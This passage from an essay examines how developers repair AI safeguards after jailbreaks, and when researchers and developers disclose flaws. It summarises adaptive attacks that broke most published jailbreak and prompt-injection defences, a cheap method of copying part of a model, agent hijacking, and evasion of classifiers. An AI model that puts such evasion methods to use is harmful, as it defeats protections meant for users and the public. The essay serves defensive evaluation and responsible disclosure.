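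Sometimes the simplest repair is to remove the feature that the attack needs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could copy the final layer of some commercial models through the interface that companies sell to programmers. For two older OpenAI models this cost less than $20. The attack needed an interface that revealed the probabilities of likely next words and let customers raise or lower the odds of chosen words. After a private warning, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Such a change protects everyone, but honest customers lose some of a feature they used. The same trade-off applies to safeguards, although this attack was a theft and not a jailbreak.

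The last option is to withdraw the defence. OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and took it down that July because of its low accuracy, according to a note on OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). Withdrawal makes sense when people would otherwise rely on protection they don't have. It makes less sense for a chatbot filter that still stops some attacks, because removing it would leave the model more exposed. In that case the developer can switch off the affected function, or the whole model, until the repair is ready.

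### A sequence of four tests

UK AISI recommends that developers begin any evaluation of a safeguard by stating what the safeguard has to achieve. For a repair, this means writing down the highest acceptable success rate for attacks and the largest acceptable share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A developer who sets these limits after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones that the repair already meets.

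The developer should rerun the original attack on the repaired version, with the same setup that reproduced it before. It should also rerun the attack on the old version, where a failure would suggest that the test itself has broken. As with the first reproduction, a handful of failed attempts proves little. Even if the attack works only 3 per cent of the time, an attacker who can retry 100 times has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

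The developer then tests variants of the attack, changing the wording, language, format and harmful request while keeping the underlying idea. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that includes this step. The researchers gave each of five repair methods a few successful examples of six kinds of jailbreak, plus about a thousand imitations of each kind written by a language model. They then tested the repaired defences on new attempts of the same kinds, altered versions that the defences had not encountered, and harmless requests.

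Retraining the filter worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions. Having a language model write text-matching rules also worked well against attacks of the same kind, but lost much more of its effect against altered versions. A developer who tested only attacks of the same kind could easily have thought the two repairs were about equally good.

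However, Peng and colleagues prepared their variants in advance. A real attacker would look at the repaired filter and choose a variant to get past it.

The third test is an **adaptive attack**, in which people who know how the new version works try to break it. Glaze 2.1 resisted the published attacks in its makers' own tests, but those tests didn't show how well it would resist a forger who had studied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence on how much this test matters. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adjusting their methods to each one. The defences included careful instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks that attackers were not supposed to know about. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences,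 although the makers of most had reported success rates for attacks near zero. One defence let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but 96 per cent once the attackers adapted.

These rates don't predict how often criminals would succeed. The researchers used large amounts of computing power and let their automated attacks see the filters' confidence scores, which are normally hidden from users of a hosted chatbot. They were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) similarly reports that single-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail against newer models, but attackers who adjust to each refusal remain a credible threat.

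Small changes to a known attack can be enough to break a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites researchers who made three changes to an attack that the developers of a defence called Circuit Breakers had used in their own evaluation. The modified attack broke the defence on every attempt. *Revisiting JBShield* also breaks a published defence, rebuilds it and then tests the rebuilt version with adaptive attacks. It treats such testing as a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

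A developer's own staff should try to break the repaired defence first because they know where it is weak. Outsiders should try as well, because staff want the defence to hold. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

Anthropic's experience shows how much the result can depend on who tries to break a defence. In its first bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on the prototype filter without finding a universal jailbreak. In a public contest in February 2025, one team found one for a later filter within a week. The contest used different questions and gave participants instant feedback on their answers, so it does not prove that the later filter was weaker. Anthropic has also reported no universal jailbreak for its two-stage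 system after 1,700 hours of testing, but the contest suggests caution about that result, because people had spent longer on the prototype without finding one.

Finally, the developer measures how the repair affects ordinary users. The developer tests the model on a sample of real requests and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a crude filter is most likely to block by mistake. The developer should also confirm that the model still refuses harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would have no false refusals.

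*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) shows how much a defence can increase false refusals. The defence alters the user's input to make attacks harder and has a second model check the answer. On 250 safe test prompts, refusals rose from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent with one model and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent with another. Under adaptive attack, the defence still reduced the attackers' success on the first model by 29.3 percentage points compared with no defence, or about 2.9 points for each extra point of false refusals. A simple reminder in the prompt gave less protection overall, but reduced the attackers' success by 11.7 points for each extra point of false refusals. Most of the defence's false refusals came from altering the input, so a developer might keep the second model and leave the input unchanged.

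A developer should test a retrained filter on requests from a different collection from the one used to train it. Peng and colleagues' retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but they note that this was probably due in part to training it on requests from the same collection they used for the test.

If the repair blocks too much, the developer will loosen it, and then has to repeat the first three tests on the looser version.

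### SABRE, a defence that three repairs failed to save

SABRE's failure is unusually easy to check because it protects an image classifier, not a chatbot. *Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed countering adversarial perturbations by filtering and reconstructing each image before classification. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper. Nicholas Carlini, who had also worked on the Glaze study, noticed that one of the paper's results was impossible, as he explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024).

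The result concerned MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits in which every pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Diallo and Patras reported over 60 per cent accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Such an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, because every pixel's brightness is within 0.5 of mid-grey (0.5).

The classifier then receives the same grey square whether the original was a 3 or an 8, so no defence can do better than guessing. With ten digits that are about equally common, a guess is right about 10 per cent of the time. A score above 60 per cent therefore meant that the simulated attacker in the test had missed this simple attack.

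A second warning sign was that, in another test, the classifier was right 83 per cent of the time without an attack and 94 per cent of the time under attack. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence removes noise from the images, which makes the classifier more accurate. Carlini answered that an attacker would then do better by leaving the images unchanged, so the attacks in the paper were weaker than doing nothing.

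The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. This kind of attack calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's error and changes the pixels accordingly. The code used a rough substitute for part of this calculation, although the exact version was available, and this sent the attack in the wrong direction. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that accuracy under attack fell to 0 per cent after Carlini corrected one line.

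When Carlini told Diallo and Patras that he had broken their defence, they replied that their first release of the code had been incomplete. They published a new version with an extra component, which they said the paper had left out because space was limited and the component was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that the paper should have described the component if the defence needed it, and that otherwise the defence should have worked without it. The new version failed too. This time the evaluation lacked a substitute calculation that it did need, and changing one line was again enough to break the defence.

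Diallo and Patras then said that this repair was also incomplete and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10, another set of images. Over the next six weeks Carlini sent six emails asking for something to test, but Diallo and Patras did not supply code, describe the change or say where the paper described it. Carlini also asked the conference's programme chairs for help, without success, and published the criticism on 6 May 2024. In late May Diallo and Patras released the second repair, a change of about 300 lines that the paper did not document either. Carlini broke it by disabling a single line. A later version of Carlini's paper adds a third failed repair, from June.

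Carlini is not a neutral narrator, but the paper reprints the replies from Diallo and Patras, and anyone can check the argument about the grey square by hand. Diallo and Patras may have needed six weeks to finish the code, but they could still have described the planned change in a paragraph, and Carlini could have told them whether it was likely to work.

The two could have found the problem themselves by testing the defence on a grey square before the first submission and after every repair. Each repair changed the defence so much that the evidence in the original paper no longer applied to it. A developer who adds a component should treat the result as a new defence, settle on one version for people to test, and describe it in full.

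A similar check applies to chatbots. If a jailbreak succeeds less often than asking the harmful question directly, the testers have not found the best attack, because an attacker can always ask directly.

### Why language models are harder to test

A chatbot's test results are harder to prove wrong than an image classifier's. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on image classifiers had an exact definition that attacks on language models lack. The attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, over as many messages as they like, and people can disagree about whether the answer is harmful.

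Finding the strongest attack is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. A program can improve an altered image step by step because tiny changes in brightness have measurable effects. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so automatic searches are inefficient and people often still find better attacks. If a program fails to break a repaired safeguard, that is therefore weaker evidence that the repair works than it would be for an image classifier.

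Scoring can also go wrong, because testers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. An attack may also fool both the safeguard and the judge, so that the test records a successful attack as a failure. At the extreme, a developer could build the judge into the filter and block whatever it labels harmful, which would guarantee a perfect score. Anthropic's contest had a milder problem, because its automated judge refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including apparent failures of the attack, and the judge should work differently from the filter.

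Unannounced updates to hosted models make flaws hard to reproduce and repairs hard to judge. Rando and colleagues agree that quick repairs protect users, but outsiders cannot tell whether the repair or some other change stopped an attack. The developer could let a few trusted testers compare the old and new versions to find out.

Some researchers are more hopeful because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers, such as instructions for making explosives, whereas an image classifier has to recognise every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split such a request into questions that each look harmless. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little progress against the most determined attackers. Much of this pessimistic evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Carlini co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study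 of Glaze and the paper by Rando and colleagues. But staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, and these companies have no obvious interest in making safeguards look weak.

### Repairs made with government testers

The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, have both tested defences at OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' repairs went much better than SABRE's, largely because the testers could see what they were testing.

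In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and found two new security flaws. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during the session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

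The speed is impressive, but part of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws, which a developer can often correct quickly. OpenAI's post does not describe the fix or mention whether CAISI tried to get around it.

AISI spent months testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI access to unreleased prototypes, to versions of the model without some of its protections, and to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It could also switch off individual safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately.

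AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led it to repair the product's code, correct how it enforced its policies, and retrain its classifiers. By the end, getting past the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and developing the attack set off many warnings. OpenAI had disabled account bans for the tests, but it would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. Nasr and colleagues' success rates don't account for this kind of protection. A repair that makes an attack slow and conspicuous is useful even if a patient tester can still get through, as long as somebody acts on the warnings.

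Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repairs of very different sizes that Anthropic made after the two organisations tested its classifiers. Anthropic gave the testers several versions, some before release, along with the scores assigned to each conversation and documents on how the classifiers worked. The testers found that certain false notes in a conversation could get it past the classifier, and Anthropic patched that weakness. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. Anthropic decided blocking this one jailbreak would not be enough, so it redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attacks.

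The institutes confirm the outline of these accounts but add little detail. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the access both companies gave, including to non-public tools and details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributes concrete security improvements to CAISI's research. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for specifics. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the company's safeguards to have become substantially stronger, but gives no success rates from before and after the repairs.

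A small team cannot expect a government institute to test its tool for months, but it can copy much of the method. Before release, it can give the person who reported the attack a frozen copy of the repaired version, with the code and a full description, and ask them to break it. Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand and to make it easy for others to do the same.

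## Agreeing when to publish, and telling the other side first

Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days to repair ChatGPT before publishing a way to extract its training data. When he and other researchers broke Glaze, they sent its makers a draft to check for errors but did not wait for a repair. Carlini defends both decisions by arguing that the more patchable a flaw is, the more time its developer should get before anyone publishes it.

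A faulty website is at one end of Carlini's scale. Once the owner corrects the code on the server, the old flaw can't hurt anyone. An attack on AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data, is at the other end. Engineers could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had already copied files encrypted with the old one could now read them. Keeping the attack secret would only lead people to encrypt more files with a broken cipher, so he would publish at once, perhaps after warning a few of the most exposed organisations.

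### Carlini's cases

| Flaw | Could a repair protect people already exposed? | What Carlini and his colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting training data from ChatGPT | Yes, OpenAI could change the interface | Gave OpenAI 90 days |
| Copying part of a hosted language model | Yes, by changing the interface | Published after OpenAI's fix |
| Poisoning image datasets through expired web domains | Largely, the datasets' owners could add checks for altered images | Published after the owners' fix |
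| Breaking schemes that encrypt private data for training | No, the data is already public | Published as soon as possible |
| Changing students' records in a university enrolment system | In principle, but nobody was left to do it | Kept quiet for four years |
| Removing Glaze's protection | Not for pictures already online | Sent a draft, but did not wait for a patch |

Carlini and his colleagues made an exception when they gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing. They normally publish attacks that extract training data as soon as they find them, because during a delay somebody else may train a model on sensitive data and expose it. With ChatGPT, the data leaked through an interface that OpenAI controlled, so a delay could reduce the harm.

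The encryption schemes are the opposite case. A newly proposed scheme has no users, so no harm has been done when somebody breaks it. But each day the break stays unpublished, a hospital, for example, might release patient data under the scheme, and it could never take the data back.

Carlini found the enrolment flaw as a first-year student at Berkeley. It was easy to repair in principle, but everyone who had built the system had left the university. Publishing would have helped nobody, since students had no other way to enrol and no other university was likely to copy such an old system. This case shows that the decision to publish depends on whether people who hear about a flaw can protect themselves, as well as on whether it can be patched.

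He published the other attacks after the developers had made repairs, because each was an example of a wider problem. The dataset owners could add checks to their own collections, but no single company could stop poisoning in general, so other people building datasets needed to know about it. Secrecy might not have lasted long anyway. A week after Carlini's team published its method for copying part of a model, someone else published the same attack, having discovered it independently.

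### Pictures already in circulation

Forgers can save an artist's protected pictures and wait for somebody to publish an attack. Carlini therefore considers it "strictly better" to publish an attack on Glaze as early as possible, before artists post more work.

An artist who learns of the attack can apply a newer version of Glaze and upload the pictures again, but Hönig and colleagues point out that the older copies may survive in an internet archive. They also warn that a forger does much better with some weakly protected pictures than with none, so the old copies weaken the protection on new work as well.

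"Strictly better" is too strong, though, because publication also teaches the method to forgers who had not thought of it, which harms artists whose work is already online. Artists who have yet to post benefit from knowing about the attack. Early publication was the better choice in 2024 because the attack combined standard image tools that existed before Glaze, and forgers might have been using them all along. The choice would be less clear for an attack that needed rare skill.

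Researchers can also publish a finding without releasing everything needed to use it. *LightShed*, presented at a security conference in 2025, describes a program that learns to recognise and remove the perturbations added by Glaze and NightShade, a related tool meant to corrupt models that train on an artist's work. Publishing the paper let artists learn of the weakness, but according to LightShed's project page, the researchers share the code only by email request and only for research. A casual forger could not rebuild the program from the paper, though a skilled one probably could. When a flaw can't be patched, the developer has little justification for asking researchers to delay publication, but it can reasonably ask them to limit access to the code.

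### Whether an imperfect tool is worth offering

The Glaze team defended imperfect tools by comparing them to spam filters, an argument that relied on artists treating their pictures again as new attacks appeared. The team thought the researchers underestimated how much effort artists would put into protecting their work.

Glaze may also have a legal benefit. Shan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that applying it probably counts as an explicit refusal to let others train on a picture. US copyright law also forbids people to circumvent certain technical protections, and the team said this might cover Glaze but called the question open. If it does, an artist might be able to sue even a forger who gets past Glaze.

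The comparison with spam filters is fair up to a point. A better filter protects future mail, and the few messages the old one missed usually do little damage. But a picture treated with Glaze has to resist every method anyone invents for as long as forgers want the artist's style.

Even so, a weak tool can do more good than harm. Suppose forgers target 100 artists. Without the tool, 10 of them keep their work offline and the forgers copy the other 90. With the tool, all 100 post their work and the tool stops 20 per cent of the forgers, so there are 80 forgeries, 10 fewer than without it. But if 40 artists would have kept their work offline without the tool, there would have been only 60 forgeries, so the tool adds 20. In general, the tool reduces forgery if the share of forgers it stops is larger than the share of artists who post only because of it. This ignores what artists gain by showing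 their work and the slight damage the perturbation does to each picture.

The Glaze team and its critics were partly answering different questions. The spam filter argument is about whether to offer an imperfect tool, while Carlini's rule is about how long to delay the news when somebody breaks it. The first is no reason for delay, and the team did not object to the timing in its reply. Somebody could consistently recommend Glaze to artists and want every attack on it published within days. Prompt news even makes an imperfect tool easier to defend, because artists who posted only because of the tool can stop once they know it has failed.

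### The ninety-day embargo in 2026

If the developer can fix the flaw, researchers have a reason to wait before publishing, and for years the usual limit was 90 days. By late 2026, few people defended 90 days as a long-term rule. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Google's Project Zero was dropping its 90+30 policy. The team now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the vendor has released a patch. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

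Project Zero no longer waits an extra 30 days for users to install a patch before publishing the details of a flaw. Attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. AI has also increased the number of flaws to handle. In some products where the team used to find a few a year, it now finds several a week.

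Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) came three days later and covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90 for all. It argues that the old limit was based on the assumption that repairs take a long time and that two people rarely find the same bug. AI can now help write the repair, and when one model finds a bug, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

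A small calculation shows how much the second point matters. If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw is one in a thousand each day, the chance that somebody finds it within 90 days is about 9 per cent (1 − 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 0.09). If AI raises the daily chance to one in a hundred, the chance is about 60 per cent within 90 days and 26 per cent within 30. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no numbers, so the true daily rate could be quite different from either of these.

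The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an embargo that lasted only hours because other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No patch was ready, and Microsoft confirmed within a day that attackers were exploiting the flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who maintains large open-source projects that allow embargoes of up to 90 days, says that handling so many reports in private is straining the projects' processes. In an earlier message, which Tarreau (2026) quotes, Stanley was tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw that a researcher found with AI, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Dahlman (2026) mentions in the same discussion that the mailing lists where it took place already limit embargoes to 14 days.

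The remaining argument for 90 days is that many vendors can't yet work faster. Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the period abruptly would expose users to unrepaired flaws. They also feared that companies would repair the flaws with the nearest deadlines instead of the most dangerous ones, and that some would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Silvanovich accepts that a delay still has some short-term benefit, so the limit falls in stages. Anthropic will agree to longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure and in technical standards.

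A recent case suggests that the vendors have a point. In August 2026 the security company Wiz used AI models to help find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, PHP's maintainers acknowledged the report on 21 September, and patches came out on 21 October, 58 days after the report and just inside a 60-day limit. Under a 30-day limit, Wiz would have published two days after the acknowledgement, with no patch available. But a shorter deadline might also have produced a quicker answer, since the maintainers took 28 of the 58 days to acknowledge the report.

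Neither of the new policies covers jailbreaks, and only some of the reasoning behind them applies. Other people can find the same jailbreak, especially now that attackers can automate the search. But when a company strengthens a filter on its own servers, attackers receive no patch to study and users have nothing to install. Thirty days seems a reasonable starting point for such a repair, since Anthropic built Fable 5's new classifier in under three weeks. Retraining a model may take longer, and the developer can ask for more time if it restricts the affected function in the meantime. For a tool like Glaze, researchers need to wait only the few days its makers take to check the draft for mistakes. Working prompts and answers about biological weapons should stay private whatever the publication date, although that does not justify the broader secrecy agreements.

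Project Zero has also stopped making publication depend on whether a flaw is fixed, because reaching agreement with vendors on whether it was fixed took several rounds of messages for each bug. Developers and researchers would have even more trouble agreeing that a jailbreak is fixed, since most repairs only lower its success rate. They can avoid that argument by setting a publication date at the start.

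### Showing the researchers a rebuttal first

Researchers who break AI defences often show their work to the developers before publishing it. Carlini writes that he did so in 2018, when hardly anyone was using the models he attacked, mainly to make sure the papers contained no errors. A developer about to publish a rebuttal or announce a fix can likewise show it to the researchers first.

The developer benefits too. The researchers know their attack best and could have told the Glaze team that its first copy of noisy upscaling damaged pictures more than the original did. They are also well placed to test a fix, since they probably have ideas for getting around it that did not go into the paper.

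Psychologists argued over a similar courtesy in 2014, when several teams were repeating well-known experiments and failing to reproduce some of the results. Kahneman (2014), in *A New Etiquette for Replication*, proposed that anyone who repeats an experiment should have to consult the people who first ran it. The replicator would send them a detailed plan before collecting data, and they would have perhaps a month to suggest changes. The replicator could reject the suggestions but would have to explain why, and reviewers could later read the whole correspondence.

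Kahneman's main reason was that published descriptions leave out details that affect the result, such as the exact wording of instructions, and that the original researchers are more likely to notice when a detail is wrong. He also thought the original researchers were at a disadvantage, because people tend to believe the newer result. Even a rumour of a failed replication therefore damages their reputation. He wanted to prohibit sending them a finished manuscript "as a courtesy", when it was too late for them to correct anything.

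A developer who reruns a published attack is trying to replicate the attackers' research, just as the attackers earlier tested the developer's claims about the defence. In both cases it makes sense for the side doing the testing to consult the other, and a side that does this can expect the same in return.

The proposal had critics. *Psychology's real replication problem* (2014), a psychologist's blog post, argues that anyone may test published work without its authors' permission or involvement. In the psychologist's view, consulting them can be productive, but the real solution is to describe methods fully in the first place. One reader added that working closely with the original researchers might bias a replicator towards their findings. AI defences need full descriptions too, as the details missing from the SABRE paper showed. But consultation would be useful even with a perfect description,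 because the developer could misread it or make a mistake in the code.

Many Labs, the large replication project at the centre of that debate, provides examples of both good and bad advice. In Germany in 1983, two psychologists found that people report watching more television when the answer options go up to higher numbers of hours. They advised the project to adjust the options to modern viewing habits. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), who ran the project, kept the original options and found an effect of almost the same size (0.51, against 0.50 in the original). If the original researchers had held a veto, they could have blocked a sound test.

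However, when the project repeated an experiment that Kahneman had co-written, it turned a two-step question into a single step. The change was noticed only after publication, and a follow-up test showed that it had made the effect larger. Somebody who knew the original well might have noticed it beforehand. The original researchers can catch real mistakes, but they can also be wrong about what matters, so the developer should have to answer their comments but not accept them.

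A month would be too long for a defence that people rely on every day, and researchers whose reputation depends on the attack could use the time to stall. The developer can avoid most of these problems by separating its warning from its rebuttal. It doesn't need to consult anyone before warning users that the defence may have failed, because a mistaken warning would only make artists cautious for a few days. It should wait for the researchers' comments before claiming that the attack fails or that an update stops it, because artists who trust a false claim may post pictures that they can never take back.

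### A week's notice

A week is usually long enough, since the researchers already have working code and only need to run it again. Suppose the makers of an image tool have reproduced an attack, prepared an update, and drafted a statement that the update stops the attack:

| Day | The developer | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Publishes or renews its warning to users. Sends the draft, its test code and results, and a frozen copy of the update | |
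| 2 | Answers questions about its setup | Confirm receipt and point out any obvious difference from the original attack |
| 5 | | Send comments and the results of attacking the update |
| 6 | Corrects the draft, or writes down why it rejects a comment | Check any passage that describes their work |
| 7 | Publishes, with a link to the researchers' reply or a note that none arrived | Publish their own reply if they still disagree |

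If the researchers break the update on day 4, the developer removes the claim and tells users that the repair isn't ready. When it has a new version, it gives the researchers another week's notice. If they find a fault in the developer's copy of the attack, the developer takes up to another week to rerun the test. The developer need not wait if the researchers ask for more time without identifying a problem, or if they don't reply, but it should not present their silence as agreement.

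The notice period applies to the claim and need not delay the repair. A company that hosts a chatbot should switch on a better filter as soon as its own tests allow, since it can correct the filter later if the researchers get past it. The choice is harder with a tool like Glaze, because artists can't correct pictures they have already treated and posted if the researchers later get past the update. The makers could offer the update early to people who would post anyway, label it as untested against the researchers' own attack, and advise everyone else to wait.

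If criminals are already using the attack, a week may be too long even for the claim, because users need to know whether the update will help them. The developer could then give the researchers a day or two and describe its results as provisional.

### What to tell users while a fix is pending

A warning is most useful when users can act on it. Artists can decide not to post a picture. Someone whose AI agent might obey instructions hidden on a web page can log out of their bank or switch the agent off. But users can do almost nothing about a jailbreak that helps a stranger make a weapon, so an early public warning would mainly alert people looking for such a jailbreak. In that case the developer should warn other affected companies and the government first, and tell the public after fixing the problem.

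Glaze's developers warn artists on its website that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that a future method may expose art they have already protected. The warning is honest, and Shan and colleagues discussed the same limitation in their original paper. But a warning like this is the same before and after a successful attack, so it doesn't help an artist decide whether to post a picture this week.

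Glaze's makers could give artists a specific warning that researchers have shown how to remove much of its protection, and list the versions the researchers tested. They could add that pictures already online may be exposed, and that treating them again does not protect copies other people have saved. Artists would also need advice for the meantime, probably to hold back any picture they would not post without protection. The makers should give a date for the next update, even if they may have nothing new to report by then.

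It has become harder to decide how much more to include. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports what happened to Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps to maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after a patch for a flaw went up for discussion, Madhavapeddy's website began to receive probes for that kind of flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a further finding that Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could find the flaw from only a rough idea of it.

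These were ordinary software bugs, but a hint could guide a search for jailbreaks in the same way. A company that announces a problem with how its filter handles translated text tells attackers where to look. It should describe what is at risk and what users can do, but not name the affected component or type of input until the problem is fixed. Withholding these details makes less difference for Glaze, because the attack was already public on the day the team replied.

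### When the dispute becomes personal

Carlini says that during their quarrel in June 2024, Ben Zhao of the Glaze team sent messages suggesting that Carlini did not care about people or about improving security, and that Zhao had made much the same accusation a year earlier. Carlini guesses that Zhao was unhappy because Carlini had broken several of the group's defences. In his public reply, Carlini called Glaze's approach "fundamentally flawed". Readers of his post see only the messages he chose to quote.

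He says openly that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles. An artist can't learn from his motive whether noisy upscaling works, and a developer who argues about motives still has to answer the technical claim. In this case the formal exchange stayed polite, and the researchers shared their code with the Glaze team.

Hostility can reduce the evidence that both sides need. Hönig and colleagues wanted professional artists to judge the forgeries in their study, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help show the limits of protective tools. The researchers had to use Mechanical Turk users instead, whose judgement the Glaze team distrusts. The accusations did not cause the artists' reluctance, which came before the quarrel became public. But a developer who portrays critics as enemies of artists gives artists another reason to refuse, and this leaves fewer qualified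 people to judge the developer's own claims too.

Such disputes are avoidable. Klein and colleagues report that all the psychologists whose experiments they repeated were supportive and helpful, even when they disagreed with the results. Where relations are already bad, the developer can have someone who did not build the defence handle the correspondence, and agree with the researchers that either side may publish it. Kahneman expected such a record to keep people reasonable "even when they are thoroughly irritated with each other".

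## Making public claims that the evidence supports

Once the researchers have had their week with the draft, the developer still has to decide how strong a claim to publish. Four statements about a repaired defence sound much alike, but each needs more evidence than the one above it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| "We blocked the examples we were sent" | Those examples, run on the old and new versions | The same attack in different words |
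| "We resist this method as published" | The researchers' own procedure and measure of success, on fresh questions or pictures | A small change to the method |
| "We resist variants of it" | Altered versions that nobody used while building the repair | A variant from someone who has studied the repair |
| "We resist attackers who know the defence" | Skilled people with a full description, trying for a stated time | A more skilled attacker, or a method nobody has thought of yet |

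The gaps between these claims can be very large. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. Its developers could truthfully have said so, but a claim that it would also stop attackers who knew how it worked would have been badly wrong. Even a developer who has run adaptive tests can only report who tried to break the defence, for how long, what they knew and which version they attacked.

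Readers often take a claim to be stronger than it is. In November 2026, the front page of Glaze's website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, described version 2.1 as including "changes to resist a new attack". The team had tested that version against the published attack, noisy upscaling. But an artist who doesn't know that this is one method among many may conclude that Glaze now stops forgers. "Resist" is also vague, since it could mean anything from a slight improvement to complete protection. The developer can prevent much of this misunderstanding by stating, right after the claim, what nobody has tested yet.

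Papers that introduce new defences can be misread in the same way. *BlurGuard* (2025) describes a tool that perturbs pictures to protect them from AI editing, and reports that the protection withstood seven existing methods of cleaning the perturbation off. For each picture, the researchers counted only the most successful method, which is stricter than taking an average, so the result is good evidence about those seven. But the protection sometimes grew stronger after cleaning, which the researchers regard as a sign of resilience. They explain that cleaning mostly strips out fine detail, where BlurGuard puts little of its perturbation, so it damages the picture instead. That is plausible, but as with SABRE's impossible accuracy, an attack that does worse than no attack is a weak test. Someone who knew where BlurGuard puts its perturbation would try a different method.

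### Two calculations

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, which sounds close to complete protection. Suppose that a filter stops exactly 99 per cent of attempts, and that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent

With 500 attempts, it is over 99 per cent.

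Real attempts are rarely independent. If the filter always gives the same result for the same prompt, sending one prompt 100 times is no better than sending it once. The 1 per cent of attempts that get through may also all use a single phrasing that works every time, so anyone who knows it succeeds at once. Most importantly, attackers learn from failure. If an attacker learned enough from each failure to raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, instead of 63 per cent.

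The second calculation applies when no attack in a test succeeded. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that testers had made 198,000 attempts on its two-stage classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/198,000, or about 0.0015 per cent per attempt.

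*Constitutional Classifiers++* confirms the figure of about 198,000 and estimates that the work took 1,736 hours. Whether the testers found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. An attack counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One attack met that standard on more than five of the eight. However, near the beginning of the paper, the researchers define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions, and by that definition the testers seem to have found one.

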